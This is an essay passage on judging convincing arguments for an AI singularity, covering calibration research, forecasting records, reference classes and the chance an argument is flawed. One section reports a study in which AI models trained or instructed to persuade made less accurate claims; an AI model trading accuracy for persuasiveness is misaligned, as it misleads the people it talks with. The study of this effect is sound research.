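It also matters who failed to find the flaw. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, holds that finding no flaw in an argument is often rather weak evidence, and that it is weakest when nobody would be surprised to see that person fooled. He mentions trick proofs that 1 = 0. One of them starts by letting *a* = *b*, from which it follows that

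(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

Cancelling (*a* − *b*) leaves *a* + *b* = *b*, so *a* = 0 whatever number we started with, including 1. Someone with rusty algebra may not notice that *a* − *b* is zero, which makes the cancelling invalid, but she still knows that 1 is not 0. Someone who has never worked with growth models is about as easy to fool with an argument about returns to research.

However, Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness applies to people who already know that the conclusion is false, and hardly anyone knows that about a singularity. For most readers, failing to find a flaw is some evidence, though weak, that the argument is sound. The evidence is stronger if the author has explained the opposing case well. Fantl points out that this trains readers to judge the argument, so they are less likely to miss a flaw.

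### Several arguments, or one argument repeated

Three independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would multiply the reader's odds by 27, raising her credence from 10 per cent to 75 per cent. Arguments are independent if, whether we suppose the claim true or false, meeting one doesn't make meeting the others more likely.

Arguments for a singularity often share a premise, so they are not independent. For example, Forethought's two reports on a software intelligence explosion rely on the same estimates. A reader who finds the first convincing should expect to find the second convincing too, whether or not the estimates are right. Suppose that, after reading one such argument, she has a 95 per cent chance of meeting another if the claim is true and a 90 per cent chance if it is false. The second argument then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06. If her credence was 25 per cent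 after the first argument, a second and third of this kind would together raise it to 27 per cent.

METR's task timings and Epoch AI's estimates of returns come from different data, so a mistake in one need not affect the other. A reader who finds both persuasive has more reason to change her mind than one who has read two essays about the same estimates.

A single argument deserves far more weight when people other than its author can check every step against fixed rules. A mathematical proof belongs near the bottom row of the table once a computer has checked it, because false statements almost never pass. The reader can then accept even a strange conclusion without following the proof. But the check covers only the theorem, which may concern a different question from the reader's, as it did in the proof about algorithmic complexity.

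### Learning not to listen

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thinks most people are right to ignore most clever arguments for strange conclusions. In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's radically different history of the ancient world, which seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds.

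He escaped by reading other cranks. They also seemed to have practically proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander had in effect found that false theories of ancient history nearly always convinced him. This put him in the top row of the table, where a convincing argument is no evidence at all. He decided to accept what professional archaeologists believed, even when he could find nothing wrong with an argument against them.

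He calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness and applies it only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He compares it to doctors waiting for repeated studies and reviews before they trust a plausible new result.

A reader can apply the same test to singularity arguments. In their strong forms, Kurzweil's prediction of smooth exponential progress and Good's prediction of a sudden intelligence explosion can't both be right. If she found both convincing, she was convinced by at least one false argument, and she should put less trust in the feeling of being convinced.

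Alexander's policy goes too far if it means giving an argument no weight at all, because that is correct only when false claims are as likely as true ones to have arguments that good. The policy also depends on having experts to defer to. Archaeologists agree that Velikovsky was wrong, but experts don't agree in the same way about the singularity, so a reader who refuses to judge the arguments still has to decide whom to believe.

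Experts can also be wrong as a group. A law student commenting on the essay had studied compulsory sterilisation, which American lawyers and scientists had once defended with very convincing arguments. When the Supreme Court upheld it in *Buck v. Bell*, only one judge, Pierce Butler, dissented, and he gave no reasons. Anyone who deferred to the experts would have repeated their mistake. Butler's dissent also shows that a person can be right to reject a conclusion without publishing a refutation.

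Alexander accepts that his policy has a drawback. He thinks only people who never learn it can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky.

### How quickly good evidence can work

Mark Xu makes the opposing case in a post called *Strong Evidence is Common*. When he tells someone his name, the listener's odds that he is called Mark Xu rise from perhaps 1:1,000,000 to about 20:1, a likelihood ratio of 20 million. Xu suggests that people who work through Bayes' rule explicitly may be biased towards middling probabilities, and that extraordinary evidence may be more common than they think. If he is right, a low starting credence is no reason to stop listening to an argument for a singularity.

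*Weak Evidence is Common*, a partly joking reply, gives the example of someone asking the writer whether he is evil. He says no, but an evil person would probably say the same, so his answer barely changes the listener's odds. The reply concludes that strong evidence is common when sources are mostly honest and there are thousands of possible answers, as with names and capital cities. Evidence is often weak when the source may lie or be foolish, and this seems especially common with yes-or-no questions.

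Most people who argue that a singularity is certain are honest, but an honest person who had overlooked a flaw in the argument would write much the same essay as one who was right. The writer's sincerity therefore doesn't make the essay strong evidence.

In a discussion of Xu's post, Marcello Herreshoff gives a reason why even strong evidence may not lead to certainty. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, no driving licence can make us more than 99.9 per cent sure who somebody is. Similarly, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an obstacle to self-improvement that nobody has thought of, and that every current argument would look the same whether or not the obstacle existed. Reading more of these arguments could never make someone more than 95 per cent confident. They would need another kind of evidence, such as the results of AI systems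 doing the research.

A commenter on the post adds the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between unlikely claims and "fishy" ones. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet we believe a dealer who reports an ordinary-looking one. If the cards come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them, because that would explain the order. MacAskill finds the claim that we live at an extremely special time fishy in this sense. People enjoy thinking that their own period is special, and would probably produce arguments for it in any century. This is a reason to check the arguments against evidence that wishful thinking can't produce. METR's timings are such evidence, since a model either completes a task or doesn't.

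### One model or several

For years, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had placed little weight on some arguments even though he could see no mistake in them. He explained why in 2014, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts whatever conclusion follows. A cluster thinker looks at a decision from several perspectives and weights each by how robust it is, meaning how likely it is to survive further information and thought.

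Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people to colonise space. The sequence thinker halves his estimate for the vaccines twice, and cuts his estimate for the space research by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent. The estimate for space research shrinks by a factor 2,000 times as large, but it remains the higher of the two because it counts so many future lives. The cluster thinker counts the calculation as one point in favour of space research, however large the result. He chooses the vaccines because the considerations he is surest of favour them.

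Each style has strengths, according to Karnofsky. Sequence thinking makes assumptions visible, so others can challenge them. It also generates unconventional ideas, leads to deeper understanding and prevents people from ignoring differences of scale. It is sufficient on its own for some engineering problems in which the quantities are well known.

Karnofsky expects cluster thinking to produce better decisions than sequence thinking, because a single missing or badly estimated step can ruin a chain of reasoning. Hanson, for instance, argued for signing up for cryonics with ten propositions that he thought were each 50 to 80 per cent likely. If one of them actually had a probability of one in 100,000, the whole calculation would be worthless. Karnofsky adds that successful forecasting systems combine several models and don't let the most extreme one dominate. He uses sequence thinking to explore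 a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice, although he believes sequence thinking is the scarcer of the two.

He also admits that he dismissed some arguments too quickly. He at first resisted the idea that aid does much more good in poor countries than in rich ones, and the case for worrying about certain global catastrophes, because both looked to him like naive chains of logic. He later found that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised. Advocates of a singularity could therefore do more to persuade a cluster thinker if they measured an uncertain step more accurately than if they repeated that nobody has refuted them.

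Karnofsky defends cluster thinking as a way to make decisions, not to arrive at correct beliefs, so it doesn't directly give the probability of a singularity. But the idea of limiting the weight of one model still applies. Suppose a reader's own chain of steps gives a probability of 45 per cent, expert opinion suggests 20 per cent and the rarity of such transformations in history suggests 5 per cent. If she gives them weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the average is 21.5 per cent. If her chain gave 99 per cent instead, the average would still be only about 38 per cent. The weights are a matter of judgement, but to be 99 per cent sure overall, she would have to give her own chain nearly all the weight, or the other two estimates would have to be almost as high.

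### Why believers feel secure

Believers in a long argument often say that its critics haven't engaged with it. In a blog post called *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains how believers can feel sure of this even when most readers reject the argument. Suppose 100 people read a five-step argument, and at each step a fifth of those still reading reject that step and stop reading.

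| Step | Still reading | Leave here | Accept the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 13 | 51 |
| 4 | 51 | 10 | 41 |
| 5 | 41 | 8 | 33 |

Of the 100 readers, 67 reject the argument, even though about four in five of the people who reach any given step accept it. When a believer meets someone who rejected step 3, she can truthfully say that 51 of the 64 people who considered that step disagree with him. She can say something similar to each of the other 66 critics. Because people who reject a step seldom study the later ones, nearly everyone who knows the whole argument also believes it.

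In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, Plotnitsky, McDermott and Bringsjord objected to different parts of his argument. Chalmers replied to each of them, and a reader who agreed with every reply might conclude that no serious objection remained.

Trammell thinks people who accept the argument should give some weight to the fact that so many others reject it at some step, even if each person's reason sounds wrong. If the share of readers who accept a step is a fair guide to its probability, the conclusion of this argument has a probability of only 33 per cent. But the argument could also be sound, because the same number of readers would reject it if each had a one in five chance of wrongly rejecting each step.

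Counting how many readers accept the argument therefore can't settle whether it is sound, but it helps to know who rejects which step. If economists who study research productivity reject the step about returns more often than other readers do, that step is probably weak. If they reject it less often, the other readers have probably misunderstood it.

### One side of the case

Many people who believe an argument have heard little of the case against it, just as people who stop listening early have heard only part of the case for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested how well people allow for a missing side. They gave students background summaries of six court cases. Some students also read the arguments for one side, and others read both. The students then guessed how many of 20 jurors, who had read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff.

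| Arguments read | Average guess (votes for the plaintiff) | Average width of the range given as 90% certain |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff only | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| Defendant only | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Both | 11.3 | 11.1 |

The students knew they had seen only one side, and the arguments added no facts to those in the summary. Even so, each one-sided group leaned towards the side it had read. One-sided readers also gave slightly narrower ranges than people who had read both sides, although their guesses were no more accurate, and in one group were less accurate. The difference in confidence is small, and the students were predicting votes, not judging who was right. But when other students watched actors deliver longer arguments on video, the two one-sided groups differed by nearly five votes, compared with about three among the students who read the arguments.

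The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments, which makes it a particular danger in a debate like this one. In another experiment, half of the students tried a simple remedy, which was to first rate whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. This reduced the gap between the one-sided groups from 7.1 votes to 2.7. Most of the bias seems to have come from not thinking about the other side, since students who did think about it expected its arguments to be only slightly weaker.

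In four experiments by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002), people often became more confident in one side of a dispute after hearing a weak case for the other. Reading only careless arguments for the opposing view may therefore make both believers in the singularity and sceptics surer of their own positions.

### Detailed stories

Detail can also persuade people without giving them evidence. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for both events.

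An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension alone, because every case of both is also a case of suspension. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman explain that an invasion is a believable cause of a suspension, and people seem to confuse the chance of a suspension if there is an invasion with the chance that both will happen.

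No individual forecaster contradicted himself, since each group saw only one version. The mention of an invasion may have alerted the second group to a possibility that the first had overlooked. That would excuse their logic, but the first group would still have forecast poorly by failing to imagine an obvious cause. The error also appears when the same people answer both questions. Asked about a sample of men, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for those who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for those who had had a heart attack at any age. When asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the mistake.

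A month-by-month scenario such as AI 2027 can therefore make a singularity seem more likely, even though each added detail can only make the whole story less probable. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. A reader who also wants a probability could borrow the wording that helped the students and ask how many of 100 possible futures contain a singularity by 2040, and then how many of those follow the scenario.

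The psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports a related effect in political experts. When experts worked through detailed scenarios for several incompatible futures, they raised their probabilities for many of them, and the total exceeded 100 per cent. The effect was stronger in the experts he calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than in hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, although foxes were generally the better forecasters. Cluster thinking resembles the foxes' approach, so people who use it should check that their probabilities for all the possible futures add up to 100 per cent.

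### Persuasion and accuracy in AI models

Being persuaded by an argument is stronger evidence for its conclusion if persuasive arguments tend to be more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues tested part of this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Special training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue up to 27 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy.

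These results show that someone can make an argument more convincing while making it less accurate. That doesn't mean convincing arguments are usually false, since the models were trying to persuade people in short conversations about politics. Models that pack a conversation with facts and figures tend to be the most persuasive, and few readers check more than a handful of those claims. The same caution applies to a long essay on the singularity with a hundred references, whoever wrote it.

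### What to do after being persuaded

Someone who has just read a convincing case for a singularity should look for the best case against it. She can ask believers which critic they have most trouble answering. If the case relies on a software-driven intelligence explosion, she might read Thorstad on why ideas get harder to find. Before reading the opposing case, she can write down how strong she expects it to be, as the students in Brenner and colleagues' experiment did. A sceptic who has just read Thorstad should do the same with Forethought's reply that rising difficulty is compatible with accelerating progress.

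She should then list the premises of every argument that has influenced her and look for ones that appear more than once. If four of the five essays she has read assume that *r* is above 1 because of the same few estimates, she has only two independent arguments. She would learn more from spending an hour on how researchers made those estimates than from reading a sixth essay that relies on them.

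Finally, she can apply the same reasoning to a different subject, as the superteacher parody does with Good's paragraph. If the argument that persuaded her is that AI progress has kept accelerating and will therefore soon become almost infinitely fast, the same argument could have been made in 1960 about the world's population. Population growth later slowed for reasons that past population figures didn't show. She needs evidence about what could slow AI research in the same way, and the argument doesn't provide any.

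## Comparing the claim with the record of past forecasts

Someone who can't find a fault in an argument can still ask how often people have been right when they were equally sure. Psychologists have measured this for questions about general knowledge and politics. There is much less data on predictions of events decades away.

### How often people are right when they feel certain

In the 1977 paper *Knowing with Certainty*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general-knowledge questions, such as which of two causes of death is more common, and asked for the odds that their answers were right. When people gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were wrong roughly one time in ten. Their calibration, the match between the probabilities they stated and how often they were right, was very poor at this extreme. Many took their odds seriously enough to be willing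 to bet money on them.

Tetlock found something similar in political forecasts. He collected some 28,000 predictions from about 280 economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15 per cent of the events these experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not.

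In this study, the experts who most often said "certain" and "impossible" were the hedgehogs, who relied on one big idea. As a group they did worse than random guessing, while the foxes did somewhat better than chance, so certainty was a sign of a poor forecaster. People often exaggerate this result. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study did not show that experts do no better than chance.

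Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed nearly 500,000 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in a tournament run for American intelligence agencies. On average, the volunteers were 65.4 per cent confident and were right 63.3 per cent of the time, which is excellent calibration. But the forecasts they made with absolute certainty were right only 84 per cent of the time, less often than those they made with 95 per cent confidence, which were right 90 per cent of the time.

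These figures don't give the probability that a person who is certain of a singularity is right. The agencies had deliberately chosen hard questions, and forecasters who are certain about easier ones, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, will be right more than 84 per cent of the time. But the tournament's questions stayed open for an average of 114 days, and forecasters saw their scores regularly. Someone forecasting a singularity has to look much further ahead and gets no such feedback. If she claims to be 99.9 per cent sure, she needs to explain why her certainty is more reliable than theirs.

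### Forecasts for ten years or more

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts at least ten years ahead and found little he could learn from. Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a program that passes IQ tests and can do nothing else would count. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, which was only slightly too high. But even precise forecasters seldom said how confident they were, which makes their records hard to judge, because someone who is right half the time has forecast well if she claimed 50 per cent confidence but badly if she claimed 90.

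It is also hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were. Anyone can build a perfect record by making easy predictions, such as that large countries will still exist in ten years. Muehlhauser wanted to compare forecasters against a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, but most studies don't allow it. Most forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, since nobody had planned to check.

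The studies that do give success rates disagree. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) reports that Fye and colleagues found technology forecasts 38 to 39 per cent successful up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent successful beyond that. It also describes an exercise in which 13 of 18 long-range predictions came true. The rates may differ only because one group attempted harder questions. Assessments of professional futurists also conflict. According to *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu checked many of their predictions in detail and judged the record quite bad, while Karnofsky's verdict was more favourable.

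Tetlock's own project provides the best evidence, though the sample is tiny. In 1988 and 1997 he asked small groups of forecasters, 13 and 34 people respectively, which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes of borders. By 2022 all these forecasts could be scored. Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score,

(f − x)²

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

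| Topic | Specialists' average | Other forecasters' average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Nuclear specialists forecast clearly better than the others, even over 25 years, while border specialists had no advantage. Accuracy fell over longer periods on both topics, but two and a half times as fast for borders. So long-range forecasting is possible for some subjects, but a forecaster's expertise alone doesn't show whether a subject is one of them. The nuclear result is also fragile, because the specialists' advantage disappeared when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022.

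They had also chosen questions about things that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, whereas a singularity would be fast and unprecedented. The closest encouraging case is probably Moore's law, which *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes as a strong indicator of progress in semiconductors for nearly 50 years. But Moore's law predicted the number of transistors on a chip, not what people would do with them.

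### Dates for the singularity

People have been predicting something like a singularity for more than a century. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams proposed a general "Law of Acceleration" based on the rate at which coal production doubled. Fisher and Severini report that he later extended it to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

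| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Progress goes to infinity by 2025 | Did not happen |
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, "more probable than not" | Did not happen |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within 30 years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Did not happen by 2023; wider range still open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | A singularity in 2021 | Did not happen; he had disowned the date long before |

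Adams predicted an infinite rate of progress from the growth of coal mining. Neither his reasoning nor the event he predicted has anything to do with language models, so his forecast should not count as a near miss just because its date fell in a period of rapid progress in AI.

Good's miss isn't much of a failure on its own, because "more probable than not" leaves room for being wrong. If Adams, Good and Yudkowsky had each meant a 60 per cent chance, and their chances of being right were independent, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of all three missing. The record therefore suggests that people who give dates for a singularity choose dates that are too early or are too sure of them. It is much weaker evidence about whether a singularity will ever happen, because people can predict a real event too early several times.

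The list is also a poor sample, because people remember famous forecasts and sceptics rarely give dates. I have not left out any successful forecasts, since there have been none.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to results AI later achieved, including on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

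| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had the best general records but did worst on AI. Another common scoring rule gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability they gave to something that happened. For the olympiad result, the superforecasters' penalty is 3.8 and the specialists' is 2.5. A sceptic who had been certain that AI would not win gold by 2025 would get an infinite penalty, which no later success could offset.

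Forecasters have also considered much harder mathematics than the olympiad's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The experts gave it 60 per cent. If *f* is the chance in each year, the chance over *T* years is

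1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

so 60 per cent over 15 years corresponds to about 6 per cent a year. The experts therefore thought such a result likely by 2040 but unlikely in any particular year.

Forecasters underestimated AI progress in the tournament, but they don't always underestimate technology. The same participants expected far too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Forecasts of AI progress aren't always too low either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, partly because some forecasters relied on how hard the test looked and ignored the trend.

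Extending trends also worked well in the tournament. Neither individual forecasters nor even the group's median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That supports extending a trend for the two or three years these questions covered, but not to infinity.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Those who were right about benchmarks were not consistently more or less worried about what AI would do by 2100, so trusting the most accurate short-range forecasters does not settle the longer-range dispute.

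### What panels of experts expect

In April and May 2026 the institute asked its panel when artificial general intelligence would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
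- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 per cent probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Supposing that this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. People often quote these dates without the "supposing". Multiplying the two medians gives a rough unconditional figure for the experts:

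0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts put the chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 at about 40 per cent, not 50. By the same method, they put the chance of reaching it by 2039 at about 20 per cent.

A machine could do office work superbly without setting off an explosion, so the milestone is not a singularity. The panel also answered a question that comes closer, rating AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave level 9 a 24 per cent chance and level 10 an 11 per cent chance, while superforecasters gave them 23 and 8.5 per cent. Anyone who is certain that a singularity will occur by 2040, or certain that it won't, therefore disagrees with most of these people by a wide margin.

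Both groups had raised their estimates since the previous summer. An average can change simply because different people answer, so the institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who had responded both times. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) avoids the same problem by following individuals.

The panel may still be too cautious. Its experts expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The survey also came half a year before METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

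Surveys of AI researchers have a different weakness, which is that their answers are inconsistent. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be much closer. A survey a year earlier had put the date for tasks at 2060. Answers that shift by 69 years with the wording, and by 13 years between surveys a year apart, are weak evidence for any particular date.

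### Choosing what to compare a singularity with

A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how often claims of a given kind come true. The choice of class can affect the estimate more than anything else. Tetlock's 1997 list had 21 candidates for becoming an open nuclear power, and two of them, Pakistan and North Korea, did so within 25 years, a rate of about 10 per cent. If the list had included all 200 or so countries, the rate would have been 1 per cent. Tetlock and colleagues left out countries such as Iceland because those countries lacked the programmes or the capacity that lead to a bomb. Narrowing a class this way is sensible, but it requires knowing what causes the outcome.

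Sceptics often group the singularity with failed predictions of apocalypse. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* dates popular fears that technology will destroy civilisation to the end of the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Later fears included nuclear fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution and global warming.

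That makes seven predictions and no destroyed civilisation. With so few cases, a common way to estimate a rate is Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2) = 1/9, or 11%

Several of the seven don't belong in the count, however. Fallout and nuclear winter were supposed to follow a nuclear war, which hasn't happened, and global warming is still going on. Governments cleaned up much of the pollution because people had warned them. If we leave out these four, only three clear failures remain, and the rule gives 20 per cent. If we instead add enough religious predictions of doom to make a hundred failures, it gives 1 per cent.

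Other people compare the singularity with major technologies or with past accelerations of growth. Hanson's history has two accelerations, farming and industry. If we count by years, two in about 10,000 years makes the chance of another in the next 14 tiny. But the farming economy doubled only about ten times before the industrial era, and the economy now doubles far more often. If accelerations depend on the amount of growth rather than the number of years, another is much more likely soon.

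The table gives rough starting probabilities for a singularity by the end of 2040.

| Reference class | Record | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Technological apocalypses | None of 7 | 11% |
| Technological and religious apocalypses | None of 100 (illustrative) | 1% |
| Technologies of the millennium | One in 1,000 years | 1.4% |
| Technology forecasts for 11 years or more | 14% successful | 14% |
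| Accelerations of growth, counted in years | Two in 10,000 years | 0.3% |
| Accelerations of growth, counted in doublings | One in ten doublings | 9% |

The highest figure is nearly fifty times the lowest, and there is some case for using each class. None of the figures is anywhere near certainty that a singularity will happen, and none justifies treating it as impossible.

### Loose appeals to the outside view

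Forecasters call this use of reference classes "taking the outside view". In a 2021 post called *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complained that people now use the phrase for many other things, including deferring to experts, extending a trend, drawing a single analogy and distrusting conclusions that sound weird. Some of these may be good methods. But the outside view earned its reputation from research on counting how often similar events had happened, and people now use that reputation to justify methods the research never tested. He recommended dropping the phrase and naming the method instead.

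He is right about the evidence, which is limited even for the original method. In the tournament that Moore and colleagues studied, an hour of training roughly halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points. The training taught them to consider how often similar events had occurred, but it also covered averaging opinions, statistical models and common biases, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from reference classes.

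Someone who says "people have always predicted the end of the world, so the outside view is that AI won't transform it" has drawn an analogy without counting any cases. She should say which predictions she means, how she found them, and whether the claim about AI shares the features that made them fail. Believers who compare AI only with electricity and the steam engine have the same problem, because they chose technologies that succeeded.

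### Nobody left to record a success

The class of failed apocalypses is also flawed because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to add it to the list. Suppose a civilisation faces ten independent threats. If each has a 10 per cent chance of destroying it, the civilisation has a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all. If each has only a 0.1 per cent chance, it has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. In both cases the survivors have a list of ten failed predictions of doom, so they cannot tell from the list whether the threats were serious or trivial.

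Philosophers disagree about whether the survivors can learn anything from their own existence. If they can, their survival is modest evidence that the threats were small, because it is 2.8 times as probable with the small threats as with the large ones. Otherwise, they have to judge the threats in other ways, such as by how often a disaster began and stopped short of extinction.

This objection applies only to predictions that everyone will die. Baldwin's prediction could have come true and left plenty of witnesses, and so could most versions of the singularity. Believers who expect the singularity to make people rich and healthy can't use the objection to excuse a missed date.

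### Adjusting for what is known about AI

A reader who has looked at several reference classes might settle on a starting probability of 5 per cent for a singularity by 2040, within a range of 0.3 to 14 per cent. She should then adjust for what makes AI different from the other cases. Suppose she thinks that AI as capable as today's had an 80 per cent chance of existing by 2026 if a singularity is coming by 2040, and a 16 per cent chance if it isn't. Her likelihood ratio is 80/16, or 5. Someone who considers the evidence stronger might choose a ratio of 20.

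| Starting probability | After a likelihood ratio of 5 | After a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.5% | 6% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% |
| 14% | 45% | 77% |

The reference class still matters after the adjustment, but specific evidence can outweigh it. Raising an estimate from 14 per cent to 99 per cent requires evidence about 600 times as probable with a singularity as without one. A sceptic going from 5 per cent down to 0.1 per cent needs evidence about 50 times as probable without a singularity as with one. A list of past forecasts can't provide evidence that strong in either direction.

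She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The experts who gave 11 per cent to level 10 on Silver's scale already knew what AI could do in May 2026. If she starts from their figure, she should adjust only for what has happened since, such as METR's report on Anthropic. If she thinks this news is twice as likely if a change of that size is coming as it is otherwise, her estimate rises from 11 per cent to about 20.

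## Deciding whether certainty is ever warranted

Even if a reader can't fault an argument that a singularity is 99.9 per cent likely, she shouldn't be 99.9 per cent sure that one will occur, because the argument may contain a mistake that neither she nor its author has noticed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for this. The paper is about scientists' claims that a catastrophe is almost impossible, but its arithmetic also applies to claims that an event is almost certain.

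### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

Let *X* be the event and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. The argument supplies only P(X | A), the probability of the event supposing that the argument is sound. The probability of the event itself is

P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a believer's argument gives a singularity 99.9 per cent. She is 80 per cent sure that the argument is sound, and if it isn't, she would put the probability at 30 per cent. Her credence should be

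0.999 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.859

or about 86 per cent. Raising the argument's figure from 99.9 to 100 per cent would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

A denier has an argument that puts the probability at one in a million. He is 99 per cent sure that it is sound, and would otherwise say 5 per cent:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

That is about one in 2,000, or 500 times the figure his argument gave. Nearly all of that probability comes from the 1 per cent chance that he has made a mistake.

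| Chance that the argument is sound | Believer's credence | Denier's credence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 1 in 40 |
| 80% | 86% | 1 in 100 |
| 95% | 96% | 1 in 400 |
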